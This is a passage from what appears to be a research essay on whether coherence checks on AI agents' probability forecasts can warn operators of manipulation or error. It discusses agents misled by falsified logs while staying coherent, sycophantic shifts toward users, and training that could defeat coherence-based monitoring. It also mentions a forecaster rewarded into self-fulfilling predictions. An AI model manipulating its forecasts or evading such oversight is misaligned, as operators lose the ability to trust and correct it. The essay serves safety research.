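Dragonevskiy proves that wording can have this effect even on a perfect predictor of text. Suppose two authors write equally often about an upgrade. One always calls it safe and writes formally 60% of the time. The other always calls it dangerous and writes formally 40% of the time. A model that has learned this perfectly will answer "safe" with probability 0.6 to a formal question and 0.4 to an informal one. Style was evidence about who wrote the training text, but the person asking can choose either style, and that choice is not evidence about the upgrade.

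In Dragonevskiy's experiments on small models, answers within any one format were close to coherent. Bets that combined answers from different formats, or answers about a claim and its negation, guaranteed a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked. An operator who tests an agent in only one format could miss most of the incoherence.

The form of the requested answer can also matter. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models for several candidate estimates. Asking them to attach a weight to each estimate widened the gap between their answers to differently framed versions of a question by 3.9 percentage points.

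### Seven irrelevant notes

Andrews and Sarkar tested irrelevant content directly. Into their questions about stock returns they inserted a short note from the person requesting the forecast:

| What the requester mentioned | Effect on incoherence |
|---|---|
| A gut feeling that the probability is around 70%, from someone who knows little about forecasting | One of the two largest increases |
| Optimism | One of the two largest increases |
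| Fear about what the stock might do | Significant increase |
| A phone battery at 70% | Significant increase |
| Having had coffee that morning | Significant increase |
| Having about 10% of their savings in the company | Significant increase |
| A love of gambling | No significant increase reported |

The increase could reach an order of magnitude, which would take the guaranteed profit from 0.002 to roughly 0.02.

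The gut feeling probably made the forecasts so much less coherent because the same 70% came with all 14 questions. Suppose a forecaster would otherwise give an event 0.16 and its opposite 0.84, but moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 0.70. The answers become 0.214 and 0.826, which add up to 1.04. A stranger's 70% can't be right for both an event and its opposite, so a model that gives it any weight in both cases makes incoherent forecasts.

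Optimism, by contrast, might reflect real knowledge of the company, but a coherent forecaster who took it as evidence would have adjusted all the forecasts to match.

This experiment used GPT-OSS-120B, which had been the most coherent of the 15 models without any notes, so a model that is coherent on clean questions may not stay coherent once somebody adds a distraction. However, Andrews and Sarkar measured how far the forecasts contradicted each other, not how far they moved. A note could have shifted every forecast consistently without changing the incoherence score, or scattered them at random and raised the score without giving anybody control. They also tried the notes on only one model, so the experiment can't show whether incoherent models are easier to influence than coherent ones.

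### Are incoherent models easier to sway?

There is a plausible reason to expect incoherence to reveal that an agent can be manipulated. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) links a model's tendency to accept claims it can't refute with its tendency to give incompatible claims probabilities that add up to more than 1. If mentioning a claim raises the probability a model gives it, both faults follow, and whoever chooses which claim to mention can move the forecast.

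The closest available data are in *BASIL*. The researchers asked models how likely an outcome was before and after some evidence, and how likely the evidence was in each case. The "Bayesian error" is the typical gap between a model's updated forecast and the one that Bayes' theorem gives from its other answers. They then added that the user believed the outcome would happen, and measured the shift towards the user's opinion in log-odds. They did all this once by asking each question a single time and once by asking it five times:

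| Model | Error, asked once | Shift, asked once | Error, asked five times | Shift, asked five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.197 | 0.40 | 0.251 | 0.56 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.257 | 0.29 | 0.268 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.269 | 0.15 | 0.244 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.293 | 0.55 | 0.303 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.307 | 1.16 | 0.310 | 0.51 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.454 | 0.64 | 0.382 | 0.17 |

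A shift of 1.16 turns a forecast of 50% into 76%, while a shift of 0.15 turns it into 54%.

Models with larger errors tended to shift more when the researchers asked once (rank correlation 0.71), but not when they asked five times (−0.20). A user's opinion might also be real evidence, so the researchers measured how much more the models shifted when an opinion came from the user than when the same opinion came from a third party. Using only this extra shift, the correlations are 0.66 and 0.71. With six models, any of these correlations could be due to chance, and a link could mean only that weak models are worse at both tasks.

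GPT-4o mini shows why a rise in incoherence is an unreliable sign that a model can be manipulated. In the five-question version, the user's opinion shifted it more than any other model, yet its Bayesian error fell from 0.251 to 0.156, so an operator watching for a rise in incoherence would have seen an improvement. The model had often reacted too little to the evidence, and the user's opinion happened to push it in the right direction.

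Other research suggests that how easily a model is influenced depends more on what it can check and how confident it is. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) reports that eight models almost always held on to well-established facts under pressure. On puzzles, they gave in more often when refuting the user's answer took more clues, and the user's tactic made hardly any difference. If that carries over to agents, their forecasts about rejected actions should be especially easy to influence, since they are so hard to verify.

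*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Owusu and Feldman on *anchoring*, the pull of an arbitrary number on an estimate. They found that confident models could resist the number even when they were wrong, while unsure models remained susceptible even when they were accurate. Jhang's review of anchoring studies finds no simple relationship between a model's ability and its susceptibility. Two studies found less anchoring in reasoning models, but Lou and Sun found that it persisted in stronger GPT models even when they were told to ignore the number.

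Repeated forecasts might still give some warning of persuasion. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) reports that models' confidence gradually declined before they changed their answers. But asking the models how confident they were made them easier to persuade. An operator should therefore put such questions to copies of the agent rather than to the working agent.

### Lies that fit together

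The most serious limit is that false evidence can leave an agent perfectly coherent. Take the earlier agent that prefers to migrate on quiet nights, when a migration carries a risk of 0.1 instead of the 0.5 on busy nights. Tonight is busy, but the traffic log contains a false entry that makes it look quiet. The agent believes the log and answers:

- P(A) = 0.9, the probability that it will migrate.
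- P(O | A) = 0.1 and P(O | not A) = 0.05, the risks of an outage with and without a migration.
- P(O and A) = 0.09 and P(O) = 0.095.

These forecasts satisfy every law, and rewording the questions won't change that. The agent's risk forecast of 0.1 is below the company's limit of 0.19, so the migration goes ahead even though the real risk is 0.5.

Asking more questions wouldn't expose the lie. When a coherent forecaster accepts a claim it considered possible and updates by Bayes' theorem, its new forecasts are coherent whether or not the claim is true. Coherence can even help hide a lie, because a less coherent agent might update some forecasts but not others, and the mismatch could lead an operator to check the log.

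Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, measured how much false reports about outcomes can affect an agent's choices. Their agents did household chores in a text game and chose among four actions, each with a note describing what would happen next. The researchers were studying planning, not deception, but in one version they reversed the notes, so that actions that would work appeared to fail and impossible ones appeared to succeed:

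| Model | Correct choices, no notes | Correct choices, true notes | Correct choices, reversed notes | Impossible actions chosen, no notes | Impossible actions chosen, reversed notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.7% | 78.7% | 57.9% | 20.7% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 85.3% | 93.8% | 77.8% | 3.7% | 12.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.3% | 93.3% | 75.5% | 2.6% | 9.1% |

The agents' tendency to use the notes helped them when the notes were true and hurt them when they were false, so training an agent to ignore what it reads would be a poor defence. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) distinguishes the requirement that a model's answer stay the same under pressure from the requirement that it change with the evidence. A model can meet either requirement without meeting the other, and an agent that meets both will still be misled by a convincing false log.

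### Checking the evidence itself

An operator can catch a consistent lie only by comparing the agent's evidence with something the liar couldn't alter. To find out which evidence matters, the operator can first give copies of the frozen agent the same files with one source removed and ask for the forecast again. If removing the traffic log raises the forecast from 0.1 to 0.3, the decision depends on that log. The operator can then read the current traffic directly from the network equipment.

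Removing one file at a time won't expose a lie that appears in two files, because the remaining copy will still support the forecast. It's better to remove, all at once, everything that a single person or system could have written. A sandbox test can also expose a false forecast, but not if the operator bases the sandbox's traffic on a log that contains the same lie.

Asking the agent to imagine the outcome more carefully is no substitute for showing it the true outcome. In Chen and Chen's experiment, the agents' own predictions of what each action would do changed the accuracy of single choices by at most 1.2 percentage points, while true observations added between 8 and 11. In one case, Llama was already at a garbage can but predicted that going to it would reveal the CD it needed, and it chose this useless move over picking up the CD. The true observation, that nothing happens, would have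 corrected the mistake.

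## Can coherence be trained, and would the warning survive?

Training can make language models more coherent, and arithmetic can make their forecasts coherent without training. But contradictions are useful to an operator because they point to forecasts that are probably wrong, and a model that has learned not to contradict itself may be wrong just as often. Nobody appears to have tested whether contradictions still point to errors after such training.

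### Moving forecasts to the nearest coherent set

The simplest repair leaves the model alone and changes its numbers. Suppose an agent gives an outage a probability of 0.5 and no outage 0.6. The nearest pair that adds up to 1 is 0.45 and 0.55. If the true probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7, the repair has this effect:

| | Outage | No outage | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.050 |
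| Repaired forecasts | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.045 |

The error falls by 0.005, which is the squared distance the forecasts moved (0.05² + 0.05²). *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) proves that the expected total Brier penalty falls by at least this squared distance if the true probabilities obey the law used for the repair. The guarantee doesn't cover individual forecasts, and here the forecast for no outage got worse.

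The proviso matters when two questions don't quite match. If the agent understood "outage" differently in each question, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 could both be right, and the repair would make them less accurate.

Kotawala tested the repair on 1,876 groups of related questions, combining answers from four language models. The repair clearly improved the Brier score for opposites, "and" questions, and lists of mutually exclusive outcomes. For "or" questions the improvement was only 0.0027, which could be due to chance. Kotawala suspects a few of those questions had real outcomes that didn't fit the assumed relation.

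This kind of repair suits systems in which several models each answer part of a problem. In one of Kotawala's examples, four specialist models each estimated the chance that a different sector would produce the largest US AI startup IPO of 2026. The four sectors covered every possibility, so the probabilities should have added up to 1, but they added up to 2.50 because no specialist knew about the other three questions. Moving to the nearest coherent forecasts lowers every estimate by about 0.375, regardless of which specialist was most wrong. Kotawala also tried giving the models retrieved documents, telling them how the outcomes fitted together, and having another language model combine the answers. Each either failed to help or made things worse.

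Averaging repeated answers is another simple repair. It can't make forecasts less coherent on average, because the profit a bettor can guarantee against the averaged forecasts is never more than the average of the profits guaranteed against the separate sets. If one run gives 0.5 for an outage and 0.6 for no outage, and another gives 0.5 and 0.4, the averages are a coherent 0.5 and 0.5. But averaging changes nothing when the runs make the same error, such as when both give 0.5 and 0.6, which is why Andrews and Sarkar found only a modest gain.

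### ArbitrageForecaster

Paleka and colleagues built the repair into a forecaster, which they call ArbitrageForecaster. It answers a question in four steps:

1. It writes one or more related questions, such as the negation of the original.
2. It asks an ordinary language model for a separate probability for each question.
3. It finds the coherent prices to which a bettor would move those forecasts, as in the arbitrage metric.
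4. It returns the new price for the original question.

ArbitrageForecaster's answers can still contradict each other, because it writes new related questions each time. For example, if the language model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase, ArbitrageForecaster answers the original question by combining 0.5 with 0.6, which gives about 0.55. It answers the first paraphrase by combining 0.6 with 0.7, which gives about 0.65. Applying the procedure again to its own answers can reduce the gap, but for a check with two questions, each extra round doubles the number of forecasts, so four rounds take 16.

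Paleka and colleagues tried up to four rounds of repair with GPT-4o mini. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the repair. Negation improved most, probably because negating a question twice gives the original question, so ArbitrageForecaster works with the same pair whichever question comes first. Paraphrase came second, and expected evidence, the check based on the law of total probability, improved least. Repairing negation and paraphrase together improved both. But the forecasts didn't reliably become more consistent on other checks, or more accurate.

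### Penalising contradictions during training

Training could instead make the model contradict itself less. Andrews proposes using the linear program for this. A computer generates a set of events with known logical relations, the model forecasts each one, and the penalty is the largest profit a bettor could guarantee from those forecasts. Because the program tests all the laws at once, the model can't avoid the penalty by obeying only some of them. Andrews would also describe each set of events in several wordings, so that the penalty covers contradictions between wordings.

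The same approach could be applied to choices. Suppose an agent spends a fixed budget on two kinds of ticket, one that pays out if tonight is busy and one that pays out if it is quiet. In the first round, "busy" tickets cost 0.6 and "quiet" tickets 0.4, and the agent buys more "busy" tickets. In the second round, the prices are swapped, and it buys more "quiet" tickets. An agent that doesn't enjoy risk would buy more of the more expensive ticket only if it gave that outcome a probability of at least 0.6. The two probabilities can't both be that high, so no single set of beliefs explains its purchases. Andrews describes a penalty that detects such conflicts, and notes that nobody appears to have run this type of test on language models.

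Andrews didn't train a model with these proposed penalties. They belong to a wider programme that Pres and colleagues set out in a 2026 position paper. According to Andrews, Pres and colleagues argue that many things people want from language models amount to consistency between answers to related questions, and that developers should train for that consistency directly.

There is some evidence that training can work. Andrews describes four relevant studies:

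- Betz and Richardson (2023) trained language models on their own output, using synthetic data, and their probabilities became more coherent.
- Kim and colleagues (2026) penalised inconsistency directly and reduced violations of the martingale property.
- Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained models to copy the predictions of a Bayesian program, and the improvement carried over to new tasks.
- Chandak and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for forecasting real outcomes, and their arbitrage violations fell although the training didn't target consistency.

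I find the last result the most encouraging for an operator who wants to keep using coherence checks as a warning. If training didn't reward agreement itself, a drop in contradictions is more likely to reflect better forecasts.

### Scientist AI

The most ambitious proposal is Scientist AI, a forecasting system meant to have no goals of its own. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want to train it towards the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities you get by starting with a broad prior and updating it on all the training data.

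The training data would separate claims from facts. If a vendor claims on its website that its migrations are safe, the data records only that the vendor made the claim. Whether the migrations are safe is a hidden fact, and the system has to estimate its probability. A component called the Explainer suggests hidden facts that might bear on a question. The system can then estimate the probability of an outage directly, or estimate it for each possible combination of the hidden facts and average the results, weighted by the probability of each combination. By the law of total probability, the two answers should agree.

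The training objective penalises inconsistent probabilities for the hidden facts, but consistency alone is not enough. The objective must be zero when every forecast equals the posterior and positive otherwise, so a forecaster that coherently answered 0.5 to everything would still be penalised unless the data supported those answers. However, nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for questions this broad. The paper sets out conditions that the objective must meet but reports no experiments.

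Scientist AI would treat its own published forecasts as actions. To forecast a bank run, it would ask how likely a run is if somebody imposes the announcement of a particular number. Imposing an announcement can change what depositors do next, but it is no evidence about the state of the bank beforehand. A consistent forecast q must satisfy

q = P(bank run | do(announce q)).

In the earlier bank-run example, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all meet this condition. Separate code would choose among them by a rule that people can inspect, such as picking the value with the least expected harm, which here would be 0.1.

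Training must never reward the forecaster for what its announcements bring about. Bengio and colleagues therefore fix the training data in advance and forbid developers from choosing between versions of the model by how the models' forecasts turn out after release. These restrictions remove the incentive that led the accuracy-rewarded forecaster to announce that a bank run was certain. Later outcomes can still enter the data for a new training run as ordinary records.

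The same forecaster could also block dangerous actions. Suppose it estimates the risk of losing data at 2% if the database agent waits and 5% if somebody makes it migrate. Migrating raises the log-odds of losing data by 0.95, so a guardrail that allows an increase of at most 0.5 would block it. Bengio and colleagues note that such a guardrail needs a safe default, and waiting isn't always safe.

Their safety argument is that a forecaster would have to underestimate harm many times, in a coordinated way, to let a serious harm through. They imagine a chatbot that damages the mental health of 100 users over 100 risky turns each. If 1% of possible forecasters make any given error and the errors are independent, only one forecaster in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000 errors.

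But errors often have a common cause. A forecaster that underestimates the risk of migrations in general will underestimate ten thousand of them for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues say the figure is only an illustration and their theorem doesn't assume independence. The theorem depends on how rare dangerous forecasters are among those with similar training scores, and on how much training raises their share. They admit neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. They also exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, which may be the main danger when an agent forecasts the results of unfamiliar actions.

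### Learning to agree with oneself

*Goodhart's law* says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Paleka and colleagues warn that this could happen to consistency. Suppose the true risk of an outage is 0.2 with a migration and 0.05 without one, and training removes the database agent's contradictions in one of two ways:

| | P(A) | P(O \| A) | P(O \| not A) | P(O and A) | P(O) | Guaranteed profit |
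|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Keeps the correct conditional forecasts | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.155 | 0 |
| Gives every night the same risk | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0 |

Both repairs reduce the coherence penalty to zero. The second may be easier to learn because the agent needs only one number for outages, but its forecasts no longer distinguish migrating from waiting. Training the agent this way makes its forecasts less useful and removes the contradiction that would have warned the operator that something was wrong.

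The warning works because a direct forecast and a recomputed one can have different errors. Suppose each forecast is typically off by 1 in log-odds. If the errors are independent, the two forecasts typically differ by 1.41. If training raises the correlation between the errors to 0.98 without making either forecast more accurate, the typical difference falls to 0.2, an 86% drop in measured incoherence.

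Penalising the gap between a model's two forecasts can reduce accuracy. When Claude Haiku 5.5's two forecasts clashed in Potash's experiment, the direct one was usually better, so training that only pulls the two together would pull its better forecasts towards its worse ones.

### Keeping some checks out of training

One reply is to train on some checks and measure coherence with others. ArbitrageForecaster is the closest test of this, although it adjusts a model's answers and doesn't train the model. The adjusted answers did better on the checks used to adjust them but didn't reliably become more accurate, so those checks gave a misleading picture of progress. Results on the other checks didn't reliably improve either, so an operator relying on them would not have been misled. This suggests that the adjustment is a poor repair, but that checks left out of it can still serve as a warning.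 However, the test was small and used one 2024 model, and a trained model might learn a more general way of keeping its answers consistent.

Andrews's penalty covers every law that applies to the training questions, so it is harder to hold anything back from training. An operator would have to hold back whole subjects or kinds of question instead, and for an agent the natural choice is questions about its own actions. Even then, the operator wouldn't catch an agent that has learned to give every night the same risk, because its answers to new questions would be coherent too.

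As a second reply, Paleka et al. and Andrews both suggest having an adversarial model write the checks. It would look for questions on which the forecaster is likely to contradict itself, so the forecaster couldn't prepare for a short list of patterns. Paleka et al. also suggest drawing checks at random for each question during training, which would take less compute than using all of them. These papers report no tests of either suggestion.

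An adversary would also tend to pick badly matched questions, because correct answers to them can appear to contradict each other badly. Training on such pairs would penalize those correct answers. Andrews's method reduces this risk by constructing the events before wording the questions. But no adversary can find a contradiction in forecasts that are coherent and false, so using one helps only against superficial consistency.

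### Adding real outcomes

Training on actual outcomes addresses the objection more directly, because an agent can't predict outcomes well just by making its forecasts consistent with each other. Chandak and colleagues trained on outcomes alone, and ANTE trained coding agents on the results of the steps they ran, though its forecasts had no probabilities to check for coherence. No published experiment appears to have trained an agent on both the outcomes of its actions and the coherence of its forecasts about alternatives.

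Such training would still leave forecasts for rejected actions untested, because outcomes are available only for the actions that the agent takes. Coherence could in principle let those outcomes inform the forecasts for rejected actions, but the law of total probability barely constrains forecasts for actions that the agent is nearly sure to reject, so training would hardly correct them. Rewarding accuracy on chosen actions would also encourage the agent to choose actions with predictable outcomes.

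A sandbox could deal with both problems. The operator would pick actions at random, run them from saved states, and train the agent on the results, so the agent couldn't improve its score by choosing actions whose outcomes are easy to forecast. The reward would not include coherence, so the operator could still use it as a test, checking on new cases whether the forecasts that contradict each other are still the inaccurate ones.
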